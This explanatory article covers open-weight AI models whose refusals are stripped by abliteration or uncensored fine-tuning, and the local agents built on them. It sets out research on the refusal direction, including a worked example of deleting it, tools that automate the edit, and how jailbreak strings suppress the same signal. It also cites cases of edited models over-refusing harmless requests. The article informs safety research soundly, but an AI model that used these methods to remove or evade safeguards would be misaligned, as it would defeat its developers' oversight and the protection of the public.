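# Open-weight AI models with their refusals removed, and the local agents built on them

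## Refusals, product rules and models that run on the user's own hardware

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through the developer's app or programming interface. Developers of both kinds usually train their models to refuse requests that look harmful, such as a request for working malware. Users of a closed model have to accept the refusals or try to get around them with different prompts. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove the refusals, because the refusal behavior is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned.

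Since 2023, people have published open-weight models with their refusals removed. Some use abliteration, which deletes from the weights an internal direction linked to refusing. Others train the model further on example conversations that contain no refusals, which produces an "uncensored" fine-tune. Both methods produce a refusal-removed model, which becomes an agent when it is given tools, such as a browser or a command line, and run in a loop where it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. An agent of this kind running on its owner's hardware works outside any vendor's rules.

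### Three restrictions on a hosted agent

Someone who uses an agent on a vendor's service is subject to three restrictions: the model's refusals, the vendor's product rules, and the vendor's power to monitor the account and close it. These are applied in different places, so a user who escapes one may still be subject to the others. They can look alike to the user because each leaves a task undone.

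Developers train refusals into the model itself. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods: training the model on people's ratings of its answers, and writing attacks on the model, then training it to resist them. The resulting tendency to refuse is strong but has gaps. Developers' own figures show that attackers given ten attempts with specially designed inputs got past a model's safeguards about half the time.

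Product rules belong to the software around the model. Many of the rules for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's agent for operating a web browser, concern ordinary errands. Under Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, even with the user's permission. It also cannot open adult or pirated-content sites, and it asks before opening financial ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Other rules are adjustable, and the user can choose to approve each action, let an automatic safety check do so, or skip approvals altogether. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a similar arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A second model reviews many of the agent's actions before they run and by default blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage. After three blocks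 in a row, the software goes back to asking the user. Most of these rules protect the user from the agent's mistakes or from a hostile web page, and few are there to stop the user from harming the public.

Vendors can monitor the use of closed models and close accounts because every request passes through their computers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. The number of bans doesn't measure dangerous use, since the company can also act against users for breaking its commercial terms or connecting from an unsupported region. Vendors also learn about misuse through monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving people who were using the company's own models.

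Together, such restrictions can greatly reduce what a model does for its users. CyberScoop reported, citing Anthropic's documentation, that without safeguards the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of a set of known flaws in real open-source software from a general description of each, but only 1% with them. Anthropic did not specify the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from refusals and how much from filters around the model.

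### What a harness and a local runner do

A language model on its own only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to use one, for example to open a certain page. The harness opens the page, adds its contents to the transcript and sends everything back to the model for the next step. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for this loop, including the decision when to stop, and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Most people use "harness" for both.

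Each tool call goes through the harness, so many product rules take effect there. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* compares the harness to a security checkpoint between the model and outside systems. A user who changes the harness changes those rules, even if the model stays the same.

A local runner does the job that the vendor's servers do for a closed model. It loads the weights into memory, runs the model on the input text and returns the reply. Two common runners are llama.cpp, which can use ordinary processors as well as graphics cards, and Ollama. A harness can send its requests to a local runner instead of a vendor, which keeps the model's computation on the user's machine.

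### One request in four set-ups

Suppose a woman is settling her late father's affairs and wants an agent to open his webmail, permanently delete ten years of newsletters and empty the bin. The task is harmless, but a cautious model might refuse because the mailbox is in someone else's name. What could block the task depends on how the agent is set up.

| Set-up | Refusals | Product rules | Monitoring and account closure |
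|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own agent | Present | The vendor's, in full | Present |
| Third-party harness calling the vendor's model | Present | The harness's own, plus any filters on the vendor's servers | Present |
| Unmodified open-weight model run locally | Present, but removable | Only those of the harness she picks | Absent |
| Refusal-removed model run locally | Few or none | Only those of the harness she picks | Absent |

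If she uses the vendor's own agent, here Claude in Chrome, she could probably settle any doubt about whose mailbox it is with a sentence of explanation. Anthropic's product rules still prohibit the agent from emptying the trash or deleting emails, whichever approval mode she chooses. It can find the newsletters for her, but she will have to delete them herself.

Suppose she uses OpenClaw, an open-source harness from outside Anthropic, to call the same Claude model. The model keeps its caution, but the ban on permanent deletion no longer applies to the extent that it comes from the Chrome product's software and instructions. OpenClaw's settings determine whether a deletion needs her approval. She is still Anthropic's customer. In early April 2026 the company stopped letting subscribers run such harnesses on their flat-rate plans. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw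 for Claude subscribers* explains that they now have to buy extra usage or pay through an API key. Either way, their requests go through Anthropic's servers, and the company can filter requests, close accounts and raise prices. Some users faced costs up to 50 times what they had paid before, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

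If she moves to an unmodified open-weight model on her own machine, the vendor is no longer involved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filtering and user bans all need control over access to the model, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up that control for good. It cannot recall the model later or tighten the safeguards in copies that people already have. Refusals are then the only one of the three restrictions that the developer still has in place. On a hosted service, a weak refusal may not matter much, because a filter or an account ban can still stop the user. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence-in-depth, and a downloaded model loses it. The protection that remains may be slight. In AISI's tests, the open-weight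 model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly those that involved taking apart compiled software, and the testers got round this by asking a few more times.

With a refusal-removed model, the errand goes just as it did with the unmodified model, unless the unmodified model had refused to use the father's mailbox. Moving from the third set-up to the fourth changes little for nearly everything most people want from an agent, but it matters when the request is for a phishing campaign or a break-in. By this point she has given up some protection for herself. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to carry out instructions it finds in emails, such as a hidden command in a newsletter. On her own machine, that rule applies only if her harness includes it.

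### Fitting a model into memory

Memory largely determines which models a user can run. The software that runs a model normally has to load every parameter, and Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* gives a rule of thumb for the memory this takes, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a model with 24 billion parameters needs 48 GB for its weights alone, which is more memory than most laptops have.

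Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes a simple 4-bit format in llama.cpp that divides the weights into blocks of 32. The file stores one scale, s, for each block and a whole number, q, between −8 and 7 for each weight. The software running the model then rebuilds each weight as s × q. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 is stored as 3 and rebuilt as 0.03. Nearly every weight has a small error like this. Under the usual approximation, each further bit removed makes the variance of the error about four times larger.

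Kurt measured how storing the weights in fewer bits affects Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. A popular 4-bit version was 69% smaller than the 16-bit original, and its average over five standard tests barely fell, from 69.47 to 69.15. The harshest 3-bit version was only a little smaller than that, but the score on multi-step school mathematics problems fell from 77.63 to 68.31, while the score on a test of everyday common sense hardly changed. Four bits is therefore a fair basis for estimating how large a model a machine can hold. However, these are short-answer tests on one small model. An agent may have to get dozens of steps right in a row, and Kurt's results don't show how much a small loss of accuracy matters there.

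At 4 bits each parameter takes half a byte, so the arithmetic is short:

- 24 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 12 GB
- 744 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 372 GB

Real files are larger because they also store the scales. A common "4-bit" format averages about 4.9 bits per weight, according to Mintlify, a host for software documentation. At that average, the two models would take up about 15 GB and 455 GB. The runner also needs working memory for the text the model is processing, and agents accumulate a lot of text.

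Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* (2025) introduced a model with 24 billion parameters that, the company says, fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card or a MacBook with 32 GB of memory once quantised. The software developer Willison (2025) ran the text version of its successor, which is the same size, on a laptop within days of the successor's release.

The larger figure is for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, as SecureWorld's *Alert* reported. The model uses only about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, which saves computation, but all of them still have to be in memory. For GLM-5.3, released in August, APXML's *GLM-5.3* estimates that the weights at 16 bits need sixteen Nvidia H200 data-centre chips with 141 GB each. At 4 bits, four such chips would hold them.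 Few individuals own machines like that, though they can rent them by the hour. Renting means that a company again knows who is paying and can switch the machine off, but it isn't running the model and can't readily see the prompts.

"Local" can therefore mean a laptop or a server rack in someone else's data centre, and agents running on the two have little in common. Mistral AI compared its 24-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model even at the time. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been among the best closed models four months earlier. The two comparisons use different tests and were made well over a year apart, so they don't measure the gap exactly. But a finding about a refusal-removed model on a laptop is very weak evidence about one in a data centre, and vice versa.

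Security researchers disagree about how much open-weight models help attackers. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon warned that attackers who used to buy criminal chatbots or stolen access keys can now download GLM-5.2 and have it write their phishing emails and fraud scripts. Another researcher in the article thought that much of the AI-written malware found so far isn't very good, and that attackers' skill has not yet caught up with their ambitions. The underlying questions are how competent agents built on refusal-removed models have been, and whether restrictions on closed models still serve a purpose if anyone can have such an agent.

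## Refusal as a direction inside the model: the 2024 finding behind abliteration

Abliteration applies a result from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models and found that each had a direction that controlled whether it refused. Deleting the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers had announced the finding in April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

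### Activations and the difference between averages

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers, the activation, for each one. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model uses the final numbers to choose the next token.

Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, a list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as sentiment or the topic of a text, correspond to directions in this space. Moving an activation along one of these directions changes the model's output to match the concept.

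Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction by giving each model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This cancels what the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English. Harmful requests may also differ from harmless ones in ways unrelated to refusal, so the resulting difference is only a candidate for the refusal direction until someone tests what it does.

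### A toy case with two numbers

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 5) for harmful requests and (1.4, 0.2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3.6, 4.8), an arrow 6 units long. Dividing it by 6 gives r = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 that points the same way.

Now take an activation x = (5, 5). Its component along r is how far it extends in that direction, and deleting the direction means subtracting that much of r:

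- Component along r: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- What remains: (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)
- Component of the remainder along r: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0

The harmless average has a component of 1 along r, and deleting it also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two averages are now the same, so later layers can't use the difference between them to trigger a refusal. Adding six units of r to the original harmless average moves it from (1.4, 0.2) to (5, 5), so later layers receive the numbers that normally go with a harmful request.

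With two dimensions, the deletion removes half of what the activation could express, but a real activation has thousands of dimensions and loses only one. The model can still distinguish a question about malware from one about gardening, and in the 2024 tests its scores on most measures of general ability hardly changed.

### The two-way test

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and deleting the direction sharply reduced refusals. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but wrote one after the deletion. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Since a reply can avoid those phrases and still be useless, they also had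 a second model judge whether each answer contained harmful content.

Deleting the direction does not show that it produces refusal, because it might carry something that refusal merely depends on. So the researchers also added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three ways that yoga helps physical health, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. The direction was both necessary for refusal and enough to produce it, at least in these models and on these prompts.

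The researchers measured how often a model produced the requested content on a separate benchmark of 159 harmful tasks. They tested the edited models with and without the default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Model | Unmodified | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
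| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with that prompt the edited Llama models still didn't comply with most requests. Further checks suggested that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the gap between the model families. The last column matters more for anyone running a model locally, since they can leave out the system prompt.

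### Why an edit to the weights lasts

People can also get past refusals with a prompt, for example by appending a string of apparent gibberish optimised for the purpose. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that one such string reduced the activation's component along the refusal direction to about its level for a harmless request. The parts of the model that normally drew on the harmful instruction drew on the gibberish instead. They studied only one string and one model, but the result suggests that some jailbreak prompts suppress the same signal that abliteration deletes.

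A prompt works only while it is in the input, so the user has to supply it in every conversation. Wording that gets past one refusal may also fail on the next. This is a particular problem for an agent, which may have dozens of chances to refuse during a single task.

The weights are the same for every input. An activation is the running total of what the layers add, so if no part of the model can add anything along r, the total never has a component along r. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights this way is mathematically equivalent to deleting the direction from every activation as the model runs. The result is an ordinary model file that works in a local runner like the original, and every copy has the change.

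The edit also needs no example answers. Fine-tuning a model to comply requires harmful requests paired with answers that someone has to write or generate, while the refusal direction comes from the model's internal response to the requests alone. The edit requires no training either, because the model can already answer and the edit only removes what was blocking it. It therefore can't supply knowledge that the model never had. The researchers put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. They argued that publishing the method did not substantially change the risk from open-weight models, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

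### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues called their result an "existence proof" and cautioned that the "refusal direction" might really represent harm or danger, or something with no simple description.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish the first two possibilities in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so they couldn't distinguish the directions by refusals alone. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though it makes the model refuse the same request when no question is appended.

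If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can lose its refusals and still represent a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal harm signal barely changed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developer also publishes versions from earlier stages of training. Deleting the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% of test requests to none, while a score for moral judgement moved by only 0.02. The directions for moral content had formed before the model received any chat training. The refusal direction came almost entirely from that later training, which may be why removing it affects so little else.

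### One direction or several

The stronger challenge to the 2024 paper is that more than a single direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to search for directions that passed both halves of the two-way test. In every model they tried, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive proportions to give another direction that controlled refusal. They call the region formed by these mixtures a cone. Many of the mixtures worked less well as the number of directions in the set rose, but this effect was weaker in larger models, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions and so leave more room for such directions.

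Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms, because deleting one could weaken another in later layers. The researchers therefore applied a stricter test, in which deleting either of two directions had to leave the other's strength unchanged. Several directions passed, each new one generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of them together got past more refusals than deleting the single direction that the 2024 method computes from averages. This suggests that the 2024 method finds one of many effective directions.

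*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters before and after extra safety training. It found one dominant direction that governed refusal and smaller ones that tracked features of the request, such as role-play or a hypothetical story, which people often use to disguise a harmful request.

Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests for something the model can't do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and typical pairs scored only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of the 11 made three models refuse nearly everything, including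 harmless requests. The refusals varied in style, from moral objections to terse confusion. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories.

The two views are compatible, because one direction can be enough to switch a behaviour off even if many different directions would each work. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many were needed in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. One was enough for safety refusals, and different extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. The researchers then told the models to refuse every request. Deleting the safety direction did little to stop these refusals, and even five directions extracted for this kind of refusal couldn't control it reliably. They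 had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen they made the text start to become incoherent.

Instructions may not be enough to restore caution to an abliterated agent. When Wang and colleagues told the models to decline harmful requests, deleting one direction still suppressed the refusals. Refusals survived much better when the models were told to refuse everything, but an agent with that instruction would be useless.

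Deleting one direction isn't always enough to remove even safety refusals. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) studied Qwen 3 models, which can write out long reasoning before they answer. With one direction deleted, the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers to about half the requests or more. The same edit mostly failed on the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models. Deleting several directions worked much better on the 8-billion model but only slightly better on the 14-billion one. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 edit worked on an earlier-generation Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Reasoning may be a factor. Reblitz-Richardson found that the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, could lead the model into or out of a refusal. But Winninger's evidence comes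 almost entirely from one model family, and the scores depend on other models acting as judges, which Winninger names as the paper's main weakness.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the concentration of refusal in a single direction to the opening words of the refusals in the training data. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", each training example pushes the activation towards the same first token, whether the request was about explosives or fraud. The paper measures the spread of first tokens by their stable rank, which here equals 1/f, where f is the share of examples that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is therefore 1 when all refusals share a first token and 4 when four first tokens are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, more varied openings went with a wider spread in the activations, and deleting a single direction then removed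 fewer refusals.

That result comes from one very small model, but it suggests that the single direction results from how developers have trained refusals, and that they could change this. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse through ten redundant directions. Deleting all ten raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%.

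## What else changes when refusals are removed

Abliteration has a reputation for removing a model's refusals without changing anything else. The 2024 experiments gave this some support, since scores on most tests of general ability barely changed. A small loss of ability would hardly matter in a chatbot, but it could make an agent less useful, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row.

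### Mathematics scores before and after

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four publicly available tools on sixteen models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Not every tool worked on every model, and only three tools and three models have a full set of before-and-after scores. The tests were MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems in mathematics). No score on the first two fell by more than 1.6 percentage points. The mathematics scores, in per cent, varied far more:

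| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | 40.11 (−4.47) | 43.59 (−0.99) | 44.35 (−0.23) |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | 48.37 (−0.15) | 47.61 (−0.91) | 48.29 (−0.23) |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | 52.08 (−18.81) | 72.40 (+1.51) | 70.51 (−0.38) |

The best and worst results, +1.51 and −18.81 points, both come from Yi. The gain is within the margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so it doesn't show that the edit made Yi better at mathematics. The loss is more than a quarter of the original score, far too large to be noise. Young reports how many refusals remained only for Heretic. The other two tools may look good at preserving abilities partly because they removed fewer refusals. Each result also comes from a single run.

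Young suggests two reasons why mathematics scores might fall most. One is that a word problem takes several steps, and a small disturbance early on can carry through to the final answer. If a model must get five steps right to solve a problem, a fall in its reliability per step from 93.4% to 87.8% would lower its score from 71% to 52%. Errors have less opportunity to build up in a multiple-choice question. The second possible reason is that the parts of the network involved in refusing overlap with those that do mathematics. Kurt's tests support the first explanation, because heavy quantisation, which doesn't target refusal, also hurt mathematics far more than common sense.

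### Coding and other abilities

Removing refusals doesn't always harm a model's mathematics. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports no significant loss on GSM8K at any strength of edit, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by up to 21.8%.

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested 42 edited versions of ten models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The change in average score across five tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Mathematics scores changed by between −4.0 and +1.2 points, and the largest single loss was in coding. The table shows five of the models after an edit by ARA, a method that adjusts the weights by optimisation instead of deleting a direction. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

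| Model | Refusals, before and after | Mathematics | Following instructions | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% → 0.6% | +0.4 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −4.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% → 13.3% | −0.2 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −13.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% → 10.8% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +4.9 | −1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 73.6% → 4.2% | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89.9% → 40.4% | −0.4 | +0.4 | −3.7 | −1.6 |

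HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a change of three or four points could be chance. The 13.2-point drop for OLMo 2 is less likely to be chance.

Many of the 42 models still refused often, which makes a small loss of ability less impressive. Some edited models that others had already published refused less and lost less ability. One version of Qwen 3.8 27B refused only 1.4% of the harmful requests, and its average score stayed within a point of the original's. At least for some models, then, refusals can be almost completely removed with almost no loss of ability on short tests.

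Removing refusals can also damage a model badly without anyone noticing. Heretic searches through many candidate edits and estimates the damage from each by how much it changes the probabilities of the first token in the model's replies to harmless prompts. It measures this change with the KL divergence, the sum over possible tokens of P × ln(P/Q), where P is a token's probability in the original model and Q its probability in the edited one. If two opening words each had a probability of 50% in the original model, and 70% and 30% in the edited one, the divergence would be about 0.09. Young accepted only edits that scored 0.1 or less during the search, but one of them still lowered Gemma 4 31B's HumanEval score by 53 points.

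Across the edited models, the first-token measure did not correlate with the change in ability. The 2025 results were similar. Heretic's edit of DeepSeek 7B had the lowest divergence of eight models, yet DeepSeek lost 4.5 points in mathematics. Mistral 7B had about seven times the divergence and lost almost nothing. A measure that covered whole answers tracked the losses better, though still loosely. Someone who removes a model's refusals therefore has to test its abilities separately to find out how much the edit reduced them.

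### Models that reason before answering

Young switched off written reasoning for the 2026 tests, but agents often run with it on. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) deleted a refusal direction from four reasoning models with 7 billion to about 20 billion parameters, then tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score.

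This loss is much larger than in most of Young's models. Yamaguchi and colleagues take it as a sign that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. Their method may be part of the cause. They computed the direction used in these tests by averaging over all of the model's written reasoning, which could pick up differences other than refusal, and they didn't search for the least damaging edit, as Heretic does. Neither study shows how much a carefully tuned edit harms a model's performance while it is reasoning.

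After this edit, all four models also hit the length limit more often before finishing their reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, the share of reasoning texts that hit the limit rose from 2.4% to 4.1%. When the direction was taken from the end of the prompt instead, that model's share reached 39.9%, and some of the reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. These rates come from harmful prompts that the models had originally refused, so they may be lower on ordinary work.

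### Fafuła's test with share prices

Removing a model's refusals could change its judgement while leaving its abilities intact. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes by having models bet each week on whether a share's price would rise or fall, a task on which ability hardly helps.

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which AI models play the analysts, debaters and managers. For the experiment, Fafuła kept the analysts' briefs and the debates fixed and changed only the model that makes the decision. As research director, this model chose up or down, gave its reasons and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. It also had to write a "confession", a one-sentence argument against its own decision. Four models made each decision five times, covering 60 companies listed in Warsaw over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

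The four models were Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an abliterated version of each, both published by huihui-ai. All ran at 16-bit precision on the same software and received the same prompt. The two originals made their 10,800 decisions without refusing. Because the edit had no refusals to remove, Fafuła treats any difference between an original and its edited version as a side effect.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
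|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |

In both families, the edited models were more optimistic and wrote longer confessions, with fewer words of doubt and more phrases such as "although". The market's rise over most of the period can't explain the extra optimism, because both models in each pair read the same evidence. The edited models also bet on a rise more often than the originals in the weeks when the market fell.

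Stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Fafuła uses this to argue against the idea that the edit merely removes a restraint on what a model expresses, which should have made both more confident. But Gemma's average fell by less than 0.01, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect on confidence depends on the model.

The edited models didn't become obviously worse at the job. Every answer was in the required format, and repeated attempts at the same decision agreed as often as before. The one visible loss was that Gemma less often named a specific event or price that would change its decision (85% of decisions, down from 95%). None of the four models showed any skill at picking shares, before or after the edit.

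This is one author's draft about one kind of decision, made in Polish and in a single role. Of the effects in the table, only the optimism was a prediction that Fafuła registered in advance and then confirmed. Fafuła had also planned to finalize the list of doubt words before the run, but did so only afterward. Both edited models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure isn't public. The study had no control model with a random direction deleted, so the optimism might come from any disturbance to the weights and have nothing to do with refusal. The evidence in the task doesn't clearly support any one answer, which makes a tilt in judgement easier to detect, but the same tilt may change nothing where one action is plainly right. The study is good evidence that abliteration can change more than refusals, but it provides little evidence of how often an edited agent would fail at a task.

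A downloaded edited model can behave differently from the original for reasons unrelated to its refusals. Fafuła ran into two such problems. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated conversation template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard that run and repeat it. In an earlier pilot, which compared two versions quantised by different software, abliteration appeared to make models sound surer of themselves, but in the clean data Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly.

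### Small losses over many steps

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

- 98% reliability per step: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36
- 96% reliability per step: 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13

A loss of two percentage points per step would be hard to detect on most of the tests above, but it cuts the number of completed tasks by almost two thirds. Unfinished reasoning in gpt-oss-20b rose by about two points, from 2.4% to 4.1%.

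Real agents do better than this formula suggests because they can recover from mistakes. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and try again. If an agent repairs half its mistakes, the effective reliabilities become 99% and 98%, and the chances of finishing become about 61% and 36%. The gap is narrower but still large. The edit might also damage the ability to recover. Fafuła's edited models showed less doubt about their own decisions, and an agent like that might check its work less. None of these studies measured this.

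Refusals also compound over many steps. An agent that wrongly refuses at 2% of its steps has the same 36% chance of completing 50 steps without refusing, however capable it is. Removing the refusals could therefore make an agent more successful, even if the edit slightly lowers the quality of its work.

### The missing tests of agents

A simple comparison of scores before and after the edit can't separate these two effects, because a model that refuses a task scores zero on it. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) abliterated programming models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The largest model's rate of valid code rose from 0% to 95% on one set of requests and from 0% to 96.7% on another. The original scored 0% because it refused every request and an empty answer counts as invalid code, not because it was worse at programming.

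In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) scored willingness and competence separately, using defensive security work such as repairing vulnerable code. In a pilot with four very small models, deleting the refusal direction lowered the scores of three. In a larger test on those three, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 after deleting a random direction. Compliance with misuse requests rose far more, from 10% to 47%. The test used only 30 security prompts and no model above 3 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about competence.

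All of these tests measure single answers. Even Fafuła's models, though part of a larger system, made one decision at a time from material prepared for them. The main gap in the evidence is that few before-and-after scores exist for the work that defines an agent, such as choosing the right tool, filling in its inputs correctly or completing a job at a command line. Researchers have begun to address this gap for hacking. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) covers paired evaluations of cybersecurity agents.

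A useful test would run the original and the edited model in the same harness, with reasoning switched on, on long tasks that the original is willing to do. Any difference in completed tasks would then come from competence alone. Scores on short questions can't replace this test, because a two-point drop on an exam doesn't mean a two-point drop in reliability at each step. The edited model could complete nearly as many long tasks as the original, as the best public edits suggest, or it could fail most of the ones the original would have finished.

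## The Dolphin models: leaving refusals out of the training data

Developers were making uncensored fine-tunes, which learn from examples without refusals, a year before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction. The best known are the Dolphin models, a series the developer Eric Hartford started. In 2023 Hartford released "uncensored" versions of the chat model WizardLM and explained the method and the reasons for it in the essay *Uncensored Models*.

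At the time, developers of open chat models usually started with a base model, which can only continue a text, and fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's answers to questions. Some of these answers were refusals, so the new model learned to refuse too. In an example Hartford gives from the WizardLM training data, a user playing a spy wants to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success, and the answer is a refusal to assist with espionage. Hartford deleted as many refusals and "biased" answers as possible, then trained Meta's LLaMA base model on the rest, following the WizardLM developers' procedure.

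### Hartford's case for user control, and the objections

The essay's best-known argument is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Hartford sees no reason why a model should argue with its owner when a toaster doesn't. He holds the user responsible for the results, as with a knife or a car.

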